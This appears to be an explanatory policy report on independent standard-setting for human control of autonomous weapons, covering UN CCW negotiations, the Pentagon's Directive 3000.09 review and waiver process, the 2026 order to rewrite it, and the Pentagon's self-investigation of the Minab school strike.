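# Independent standard-setting for human control of autonomous weapons

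## Who decides how much human judgement is enough

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Armed forces have had such weapons since at least the early 1990s, mainly for use against radars and incoming missiles, and artificial intelligence (AI) is widening the range of targets they can be built to find. In 2019 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that now has 128 members and works by consensus, endorsed the principle that human beings must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) observed in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the agreement goes no further. How much a person must know, decide or be able to stop is still in dispute. The military organisation that acquires and uses the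 weapon, here called the deploying force, mostly decides this for itself. Independent standard-setting would give some or all of that decision to someone else.

The United States has published more of its policy than other military powers. The main document is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

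### Kinds of weapon

The Pentagon classifies weapons by the operator's role. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The weapon may still track and identify possible targets, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer itself to the target. A "fire and forget" missile qualifies if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the chosen targets when it switches on.

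An autonomous weapon selects its own targets. Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that let a person end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Academics often describe a human as "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only if a person chooses the target, and "on the loop" for supervised ones, which attack unless a person stops them.

Whoever defines an autonomous weapon makes part of the decision about human control, because the definition determines which weapons a standard covers. Many existing weapons meet the American definition. Amoroso and Tamburrini list Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, which defend against incoming fire, and the Israeli Harpy NG, which can circle over an assigned area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to destroy. They think the definition is too broad, because it puts a missile shield in the same class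 as a weapon that roams for hours over ground where civilians may appear. The British Ministry of Defence's doctrine, as they described it in 2021, was too narrow. It counted as autonomous only systems "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", which no existing machine could do. Under that definition, a standard for autonomous weapons would not apply to any weapon the ministry has.

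The same hardware can also be classed as either autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on operating procedures, which an armed force can change far faster than its equipment. Noah Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026) gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final call on each engagement, which would make the Altius semi-autonomous in use.

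### What the law already requires

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight, whatever their reasons for fighting. Under the rule of distinction, attackers must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution obliges attackers to take practicable steps to check the target and spare civilians. Parties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must also review whether they could lawfully use a new weapon (Article 36). All these duties fall on states and people, never on machines. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft on autonomous weapons that government experts are negotiating at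 the CCW in Geneva, repeats this point.

The law therefore presupposes that somebody judges an attack. It has no explicit rule on how close to the moment of impact that judgement must come, or how much the person must know by then.

### Three phrases for the human role

The Pentagon requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it has never defined what level is appropriate. American diplomats said in 2016 that they had left the phrase vague on purpose, because the right level changes with the circumstances. For example, Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani write in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) that a system defending against drones under heavy attack may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition (a drone that circles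 until it finds a target, then dives on it) in a crowded city. American officials also say that humanitarian law already demands human judgement where it matters, and that a fixed threshold would put forces at a disadvantage against enemies that observe none.

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the legal-review provision, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 and argued that the law should require such control over individual attacks. The coalition Stop Killer Robots and many governments also use the phrase. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, an early attempt to define it, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) proposed three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions to use the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to be sure that the attack is lawful; and design, testing and training give them effective control.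 Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition, the argument would only shift to what "meaningful" means.

Supporters of meaningful human control disagree about its purpose. Some see it as a design principle that helps soldiers obey existing law. Others want a new legal requirement that would make a weapon illegal if nobody had meaningful control of it, even if a force could use it in full compliance with the present rules. The second position would require far more of states, and much of the resistance to the word "control" makes sense only in light of that.

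The Geneva draft of December 2025 uses the compromise phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and attaches a list of measures, including a responsible chain of command, limits on target types, area, duration and number of engagements, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time. The compromise failed in March 2026, when the American delegation refused the term "human control" and offered "good faith human judgement and care" instead, which many delegations rejected as too weak, according to Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*.

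At the session that opened on 31 August 2026, delegates debated the chair's suggestion to change "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is an automatic transcript of the debate. Israel welcomed the change because the original phrase, treated as a single concept, could be taken to mean that a person must supervise the weapon throughout. Britain also approved, saying that armed forces control their weapons by many means besides manual operation. Singapore objected to a separate proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement for as long as the system is running, arguing that this would be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that the law does not always require direct control over the weapon,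 but that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of each attack.

Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the convention's review conference ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Some campaigners care less about the wording than the diplomats do. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treats "meaningful human control" and the compromise phrase as interchangeable, provided the content is right.

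### The scattered tank formation

In the same Just Security article, Tan gives an example that shows how much the content matters. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to seek cover. May the swarm now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation?

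Under the Department of Defense definitions, a particular formation of tanks is a specific target group, but a general class of targets or a particular model of tank is not. The swarm was therefore semi-autonomous at launch, because a person had chosen that formation. If the brigade had ordered it to destroy any tank in the district, it would have been autonomous. The scattered formation falls between these cases. One can argue that the commander chose those tanks, wherever they drive, and the software is only finding them again. One can also argue that the commander chose a group in a place, that the group no longer exists, and that a drone that picks out a lone vehicle under the trees is selecting its own target, quite possibly a tank from another unit. Tan leans towards the second reading. He thinks the search would arguably break the chain of human judgement, and that it is unclear whether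 the commander would answer for an unlawful strike that followed.

The choice matters because the Pentagon exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review that it requires for many autonomous ones. Under the first reading, its top officials might never review such a swarm. The directive does require a weapon to break off an engagement or request further instructions if it cannot finish within the time and area its commander intended. But that leaves open what the commander intended, and the drones may be unable to request instructions if their communications are jammed.

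None of the three phrases settles the matter. A commander who foresaw that the tanks might scatter, and accepted it, could claim to have exercised an appropriate level of judgement at launch. Control over individual attacks seems to favour refusal, though someone would still have to decide whether strikes on ten dispersed tanks are one attack or ten. The measures in the Geneva draft would oblige the force to limit the search in area, duration and number of engagements, but they contain no figures. The ICRC pointed out to the delegates in Geneva that the text sets no maximum area or time.

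Under humanitarian law, tanks are military objectives by their nature. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains why this lowers the risk that a target will no longer be a military objective when the weapon strikes. A bus that carried soldiers yesterday may be a civilian bus again by then, whereas a tank is most unlikely to change in that way. But a tank can drive in among houses, and the commander who approved a strike on a formation in open country never weighed the harm to the people living there. Competent people could disagree about whether twenty minutes and a few kilometres make that approval too outdated to rely on, because the answer depends on a judgement about risk.

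### Five jobs and five parts of independence

A standard-setter, in the narrow sense, is whoever has the authority to draw that line. In practice the work involves five jobs, and the swarm gives each of them something definite to do:

- **Writing the standard.** Someone rules on whether a scattered formation is still one target, and for how long and over what area.
- **Approving a weapon under it.** Someone decides whether this swarm, with its software and its trained operators, meets the rule.
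- **Testing.** Someone measures how often the drones mistake another vehicle for one of the tanks, and whether operators can really call them off.
- **Granting exceptions.** Someone may allow a unit in urgent need to use the swarm before approval or outside its limits.
- **Investigating failures.** After a strike on the wrong target, someone establishes what went wrong and whether the fault lay in the machine, the user or the rule.

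In the United States, the Pentagon writes the standard, approves and tests weapons under it, and can waive its own review. A country could instead have its legislature write the rule and leave testing to the armed forces, or let the forces handle everything except investigation. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not let individual governments make exceptions. A high level of human control would apply by default, and only an international agreement covering a specific weapon and its uses could lower it. The Geneva draft of December 2025 leaves investigation to individual states, since it calls for "effective internal mechanisms". These jobs also depend on one another, because a rule written by an outside body is in effect only advice if the deploying force can waive it at will.

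A reviewing body can be independent in some ways and not in others. Its independence depends partly on who chooses its head and who can dismiss that person. Its budget also matters, because a force that pays for its own reviewer can weaken it by cutting its funds. Access means that reviewers can see test data, software and strike records without the permission of the people under review. Reviewers can only make recommendations unless they also have the power to keep a weapon out of service. The right to publish lets them report their findings, with genuine secrets removed, even when the force objects. Reviewers who have complete access but can neither block nor publish may discover a dangerous defect and be able to report it only to the office that caused it.

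Reviewers also vary in their distance from the force they review. A separate office in the same ministry is close to the classified information and the engineers, but it answers to the same minister as the force, who can overrule it. A separate national body, such as a commission that answers to the legislature, is outside the minister's control but usually needs a law to get the same access. An international body answers to many states and could hold rivals to one rule, but it would depend on those states for information and, in a forum like the CCW, for unanimous consent. Independence also depends on tenure, access and funding, so a ministry office whose head has a fixed term and a legal right to see everything may be freer in practice than a national commission funded by a grant from the defence budget.

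Three questions remain: which of the five jobs, if any, the deploying force should hand over, what kind of body should take them on, and which parts of independence that body would need to do them well.

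## How the Pentagon writes and applies its own standard

The office of the under secretary of defense for policy drafts Directive 3000.09, and the deputy secretary of defense, the Pentagon's second-in-command, signs it. Ashton Carter signed the original in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks signed its replacement, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), in January 2023. The directive binds the whole department, from the offices that buy weapons to the commanders who use them. The Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress because it is an internal order. The secretary of defense only has to tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days what changed and why, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for legislators.

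The 2023 rewrite left most of the 2012 policy in place and added no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* attributed the rewrite to advances in technology, changes in the department and the world, and internal rules on reissuing directives after a certain time. Michael Horowitz, co-author of the 2015 paper on meaningful human control, ran the Pentagon office that managed the revision. He had said beforehand that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the new version was helpful because a flowchart and a working group turned a vague review into a procedure that officials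 could follow.

### Which weapons need senior review

The directive's rules on design, testing and training apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but only some autonomous weapons require approval by top officials, known as senior review.

The directive does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, or autonomous systems that are not weapons. Horowitz told DefenseScoop in January 2023 that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add a requirement in the directive.

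The exclusion of systems that are not weapons may matter more as AI moves into military planning. Noah Tan writes in Just Security that it is unclear where the directive would place "agentic warfare", Scale AI's name for software agents that plan and carry out tasks in several steps and propose courses of action to commanders. A program that only ranks targets for a staff officer is arguably not a weapon, and if it isn't, it would not need senior review, even when the officer accepts nearly every suggestion. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

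Among the weapons that the directive does cover, four groups need only the ordinary approvals for buying military equipment:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to operate autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a base with people on it, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard, against very fast or massed attacks, as long as they fire only at objects;
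- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, again only against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example some kinds of electronic jamming.

The Department of Defense's 2012 version had a shorter list of exemptions. It did not exempt weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, and its exemption for base defence did not mention networked weapons located away from the base. It also required designers of semi-autonomous weapons for uncrewed platforms to make sure that a weapon that lost contact with its operator would not choose new targets. The 2023 version omits the sentence that required this. This may matter little, because a weapon designed to choose new targets when its link fails would meet the definition of an autonomous weapon and would normally need review.

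### What the reviewers have to verify

A weapon that requires senior review must pass it twice, before formal development and again before fielding (putting it into operational use). Three officials must approve the weapon each time, so any one of them can hold it up, although all three answer to the secretary of defense. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking military officer, take part in both reviews. The third reviewer changes because a different office is responsible for each stage. In 2012, a single under secretary handled both technology and purchasing, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs reviewed weapons instead of the vice chairman.

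| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| **Third reviewer** | Under secretary for research and engineering | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
| **Human judgement** | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of it | The equipment, doctrine and training have demonstrably allowed them to do so, and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement |
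| **Control of an engagement** | The weapon keeps to the time and area its commander intended, or else stops or asks for instructions; design and planned use take account of risks to non-targets | Trained operators can readily understand the controls, see the weapon's status, and turn functions on and off |
| **Failures** | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use that could cause failures |
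| **Testing** | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| **AI** | Plans exist to follow the department's ethical principles for AI | Use of the AI will follow those principles |
| **Law** | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

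This list is demanding, and CSIS described the 2012 review as "incredibly rigorous". A developer has to think about training and enemy deception years before the weapon is ready, and must later support its plans with evidence. But the entries on human judgement only repeat the standard. Reviewers must verify that the level of judgement is appropriate, and the directive gives them no scale for measuring it. The explicit check on limits of time and area appears only in the first review, although the general testing rules still require evidence that the finished weapon respects those limits.

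The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group prepares the reviewers' work. The under secretary for policy appoints its chair and approves its charter. Its members come from the offices of the three under secretaries, the department's general counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, the Pentagon's independent testing office and four parts of the Joint Staff. All must be government employees or serving members of the forces. The Army, Navy and Air Force departments have no seats, which puts some distance between the group and the services that want the weapons. But the group's task is to help the reviewers consider "the full range of relevant DoD interests", and it cannot approve or block anything.

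The group will also advise a service, on request, on whether a weapon needs senior review. The services are responsible for submitting weapons that need approval. When the department concludes that a weapon is exempt, its acquisition rules are supposed to require a written record of that conclusion before development and again before fielding, but the directive does not specify who reaches it. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected to this gap and asked which person or agency determines when a review is necessary. A mistaken exemption would keep a weapon from the officials who might notice the mistake, and the written record would help only if someone outside the programme read it.

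### A drone that hunts rocket launchers

Suppose the Army wants a drone to attack mobile rocket launchers. Normally an operator watches the video feed and chooses a launcher. If jamming cuts the link, the drone switches to a search mode, in which it flies over an area the operator marked before launch and dives on any launcher of a model it was trained to recognise.

The directive's flowchart helps officials work out whether a weapon like this needs senior review. They would first ask whether the directive applies. It does, because the drone is armed and guided. Next they would ask whether the drone chooses its own targets. It does not while the video link is working, but it does in search mode, because a model of launcher, like a model of tank, is not a specific target group. A weapon with both kinds of mode counts as autonomous. None of the exemptions fits, since the drone attacks with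 lethal force and nobody can supervise it once the link has failed, so it needs senior review.

The Army can still do research and build prototypes without asking the three officials until formal development starts. For the largest programmes, that is at "Milestone B", a decision point in the Pentagon's purchasing system. For other weapons, it is after engineers have reviewed the preliminary design. The Army cannot send the drone to war as a prototype, because any operational use counts as fielding, whatever the programme is called.

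The Army then sends its request to the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which works for the under secretary for policy. The reviewers look at the search mode, which might let the operator mark an area of up to 100 square kilometres for the drone to search for two hours. They must decide whether an operator who marks such an area and then loses sight of it is still exercising an appropriate level of judgement. They must also consider civilian lorries that look like launchers from above. The directive requires them to deal with both matters but sets no maximum area, search time or error rate. Other officials could reasonably limit the search to ten square kilometres and fifteen minutes.

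If they approve, the Army develops the drone, tests it, trains its operators and returns for the second review. The Army could avoid both reviews by leaving out the search mode, because the drone would then be semi-autonomous. If it added the mode through a software update two years later, the drone would need both approvals. Field commanders are not allowed to make such a change on their own authority.

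After approval, the Army must seek a new review if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from what the officials approved. Adding command vehicles to the target list would probably qualify. It is less clear whether retraining the image-recognition software to find launchers under camouflage nets would. The retrained drone might also mistake more lorries for launchers. The directive requires appropriate testing of any change made after the initial operational tests, which should reveal such errors, but it does not specify how large a change must be before the Army has to report it to the three officials.

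### Where "appropriate" gets its content

The United States still defends the open wording as its diplomats did in 2016, by arguing that the right level of human judgement depends on the circumstances. A US government white paper from August 2018, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, added that the level could differ even between functions of the same weapon. The research service points out that human judgement covers the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not mean manual control.

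This is a good argument against one threshold for everything but a weaker one against having any thresholds, because the directive's exemptions already work as rules for particular circumstances. The Pentagon has decided in advance that senior officials need not review a supervised weapon that defends a crewed ship against a massed attack and fires only at objects. It could write similar rules for weapons used to attack, such as a maximum search time in places where civilians live, and let the reviewers make exceptions.

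Without such rules, the standard gets much of its content from commanders, whose intentions set the time and area for an engagement. The directive also defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. These provisions guard against a machine that exceeds its orders, but they do much less to restrain a commander whose orders are too broad. A drone that searches 100 square kilometres is working as intended if the commander wanted it to search that area. Only the law of war, the rules of engagement and the reviewers' own opinion limit such orders.

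The services also write each weapon's tactics, training courses and plans for use, and they certify that operators have learned to exercise appropriate levels of judgement. The research and engineering office oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and the independent testing office oversees standards for realistic trials. Those thresholds could be strict, but the Department of Defense defines its aim in relative terms. Minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the department explicitly rejects aiming for the lowest possible level of risk, which a weapon could reach by never firing. That is sensible for a weapon, but someone still has to decide what is acceptable, and the directive leaves that decision to the department.

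The military also has doctrine, its general guidance on how to fight, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs publishes the joint doctrine that applies to all the services. By June 2026 the Pentagon had revised its doctrine on selecting targets and expected AI to have a larger role in future, according to *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), the Russian news site Life.ru's summary of a Bloomberg report. The headline, which says the Pentagon will entrust the choice of targets to AI, goes further than the summary itself, and a second-hand account is weak evidence for the details. If the account is broadly right, the amount of human judgement in American targeting could change without any change to the directive.

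The open wording also makes the policy easy to misdescribe. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). CSIS had pointed out about the 2012 version that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy, and it does not appear in the 2023 text either. The official may have been describing what the forces actually do, but they can drop a practice they follow by choice without breaking the directive. American policy also does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, a point the Congressional Research Service made because a number of news reports had claimed otherwise.

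### Waivers for urgent need

The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any of the three under secretaries involved in the reviews, or the vice chairman, can request a waiver. The official who signs the standard therefore also grants exceptions to it. The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a review once the emergency is over.

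If a war began while the launcher-hunting drone was awaiting its second review, the vice chairman could request a waiver to let the drone go to the front. The waiver would cover the senior review and its checklist, but the services would still have to test the weapon, train its operators and use it lawfully. The three officials would not check that they had done so.

The 2012 version barred the deputy secretary from waiving the legal review. The 2023 version dropped that bar, but this may loosen the policy less than it appears to. Another part of the 2023 directive requires the services to carry out legal reviews of all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the waiver clause does not mention that part. A lawyer could still argue about which provision prevails, and restoring the bar would settle the matter.

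Congress has since added an outside check. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service. Legislators can then ask questions, though notification alone does not let them stop the weapon.

### What the public knows about past reviews

Very little is public about how the process has worked. Human Rights Watch cited a 2019 finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, which was then in its seventh year. At a January 2023 briefing for civil society groups, the organisation asked whether any had done so since, and a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. That September, a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department was always evaluating which reviews potential systems needed but could not discuss the process for any particular one.

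The position had hardly changed by 2026. In March, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them. In July, Tan wrote that the natural reading of the directive was that the American military did not currently authorise deploying fully autonomous weapons for attack. He knew of no reports to the contrary, but also of no direct statement from the Pentagon. He mentioned projects that might eventually produce such weapons, including Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

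Several explanations fit this record. The review may be so demanding that developers keep their weapons semi-autonomous to avoid it, in which case it restrains them even if no review takes place. The exemptions may cover nearly everything the services have wanted so far. Or the officials may have approved or rejected weapons in secret since 2019. The public cannot tell which explanation is right, so it cannot judge whether the process works. It also cannot learn from the reviewers' decisions what they consider appropriate, as people learn from court rulings what a vague law means.

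Some members of Congress may know more, because the defence act for fiscal year 2025 requires the secretary of defense to report to the defence committees every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon must then review the directive every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The Pentagon's internal rules already required it to reissue directives periodically, but the previous update took more than ten years.

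Under the memorandum, the new version should account for the rapid development of AI, respect the chain of command and follow the administration's wider policy on AI in national security. That policy includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The policy also requires rigorous testing and systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" means the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action as needed. A person could have that ability and still be too late to stop a particular strike. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment", and it does not order the Pentagon to keep or drop the present standard. The Pentagon decides whether senior review counts as an unnecessary barrier.

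Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon by then, was fairly relaxed about the order. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, he wrote that people had expected an update and that it made sense given the pace of technology. He added that a new version might be easier for the public to understand, since the Pentagon had written the directive for its own staff, but that everything would depend on the content. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deployed, but he also saw an opportunity for Congress to guarantee the human role by law. His co-author Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thought the memorandum left open who has the authority to set limits on military AI, and he wanted Congress to set them.

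Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the 90-day deadline in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Gallego, 2026; first reported by DefenseScoop, 2026). He doubted that it allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops and asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on friendly forces. He also warned that an enemy might cause an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded system, and that a host country might respond by restricting American use of its bases or airspace. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology could be outdated within six months.

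Rounds's point and the problem of retrained software both support annual review. But developers and commanders need time to learn a rule, and a department that rewrites its own standard every year can more easily relax it whenever it is inconvenient. The pressure to field weapons is also growing. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the Pentagon wants its new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to bring the military's drone programmes together, to start work by October 2027.

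The September deadline passed without a public update. In late September the Pentagon was still revising the directive and had not released a new version, according to 谭 (2026), a Xinhua correspondent summarising a Washington Post report in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. No new version appears to have come out since, so the changes to the wording, the reviewers and the waiver remain unknown.

The Post found that several provisions of the 2023 directive resemble passages that American and Russian diplomats had just removed from the draft in Geneva, including a requirement that people review targets identified by AI before a strike. The Pentagon may be planning to remove these provisions from the directive too. But governments often accept rules in their own policy that they would not accept in a treaty, because they can change the policy themselves. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex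 on sensitive matters within the same 90 days. If part of the policy on autonomous weapons is in that annex, a new public directive will not contain all of it.

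## The conflict of interest and the case against separation

The Pentagon wants the Army drone described earlier, which searches for rocket launchers when jamming cuts its video link, and would also do all five standard-setting jobs for it. A lax decision in any of these jobs benefits the military immediately, while most of the harm comes later and falls on other people.

| Job | What a lax decision gives the force | Who bears the cost |
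|---|---|---|
| **Writing the standard** | Commanders can send the drone over larger areas for longer, with fewer operators | Civilians in those areas, for every weapon the rule covers |
| **Approving a weapon** | Units get the drone sooner, and the programme keeps its schedule and its money | Civilians, and troops who rely on a drone that isn't ready |
| **Testing** | Trials cost less and turn up fewer embarrassing results | Whoever is nearby when an undiscovered fault appears |
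| **Granting exceptions** | A unit has the drone during an emergency | Civilians and friendly troops near it, for as long as the exception lasts |
| **Investigating failures** | Commanders avoid blame and the drone stays in service | Victims' families, and the next people exposed to the same fault |

Some lax decisions do harm the force that makes them. A drone that mistakes lorries for launchers may also attack an American vehicle, and civilian deaths can turn an ally against the whole operation. But even officers who care about civilians are under pressure to be lax. The people who live in the search area have no vote in the country that decides how large that area may be. A programme manager learns within weeks that a longer trial has delayed the drone, but may have changed posts by the time a skipped trial leads to a death.

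Exceptions are the easiest of these gains to defend, because a unit under attack may need an unfinished weapon. Lax investigation is the hardest, since it mainly benefits the people who made the mistake, and the rest of the force loses the chance to learn from it.

### Speed and limits under one secretary

In 2026 the Pentagon set up one organisation to field autonomous weapons faster and began planning another. The first, the office of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems, took authority away from the military services (Scanlon, 2026, *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*). It aims to "rapidly accelerate" development, purchasing and fielding at scale, according to the department's announcement of 1 July (Seapower Magazine, 2026, *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*). The manager reports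 to the deputy secretary of defense, who also signs Directive 3000.09 and can waive the senior review.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the second organisation, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September, promising "the fastest peacetime shift in modern military history" (Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch 'Autonomous Warfare Command' To Leverage 'Super Intelligence'*). The officials planning the command report directly to Hegseth and intend to send the president a nominee to lead it by 7 January 2027, according to an internal memo reported by Vincent. Congress has to authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not come.

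Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the new command is also likely to overhaul how the Pentagon buys, tests and deploys drones. The department has asked for $74 billion for drones and drone defences as part of an attempt to triple its spending on autonomous warfare. Hegseth also chose Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich to lead a study of future warfare. Luckey founded Anduril, which makes the Altius drones. The study gives a seller of autonomous weapons a formal role in advising the buyer, though it does not set the standard for human judgement.

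No public evidence shows that either organisation has weakened a limit. But Hegseth has publicly promised speed, and a senior reviewer who refuses a weapon will now delay the secretary's own programme.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the strike killed 156 people, 120 of them children; other counts are higher. People had selected the target in advance, so this was not a failure of an autonomous weapon, and Directive 3000.09 would not have required a senior review. The strike is relevant here as a recent case of a military investigating itself.

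An American intelligence database still listed the school as part of a Revolutionary Guard base. An analyst had questioned the listing as early as 2019, but the military kept revalidating the building as a target, according to a letter to the Pentagon from Senator Kaine's office. Anonymous sources told CNN's Cohen that senior commanders, for the sake of "expediency", also bypassed warnings that information in their databases was badly out of date (*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

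The American military normally assesses a notable strike in three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target, and in this case analysts completed them within a week. In the third, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered that stage by early July, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented. Central Command, which runs the war, had also let only a handful of officers see the interviews with those involved. Commanders who were still bombing Iran could have used those interviews to avoid repeating the mistake.

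An American official defended the process to CNN. The Pentagon had assigned the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command and intended it to replace the third stage. The general submitted findings in April, and the official attributed the delay since then to failures going back years and involving several layers of the system. This may well explain why the inquiry was slow. But Central Command, whose strike was under investigation, received the findings and held on to them. Although the general was somewhat independent of the people under review, the role evidently came with no right to publish.

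An earlier episode may have discouraged a fuller review. In 2025 President Trump claimed that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, but the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that they had not. Hegseth was angry with the agency's leaders, and its director later lost his job. One of Cohen's sources said that senior leaders did not want a repeat. Even if that did not affect the decision on Minab, analysts could reasonably conclude that an unwelcome finding might end their careers.

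Outsiders have mostly failed to get the findings. In June senators threatened in a draft defence bill to restrict three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026). In July 25 senators wrote to demand the findings, according to Senator Schiff's office in *Schiff Joins Slotkin, Gillibrand, & Colleagues to Press Pentagon to Release Findings* (2026). In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), a summary by a site hostile to the administration, adds that the report had been nearly finished for months. The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November, O'Connor wrote.

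Accounts differ on AI's part in the strike. The military used the American company Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System, which included Anthropic's language model Claude. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. The base had probably been on a target list for years, and the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Software that compared old and new images might have prevented the strike. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also concluded that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not played a decisive role.

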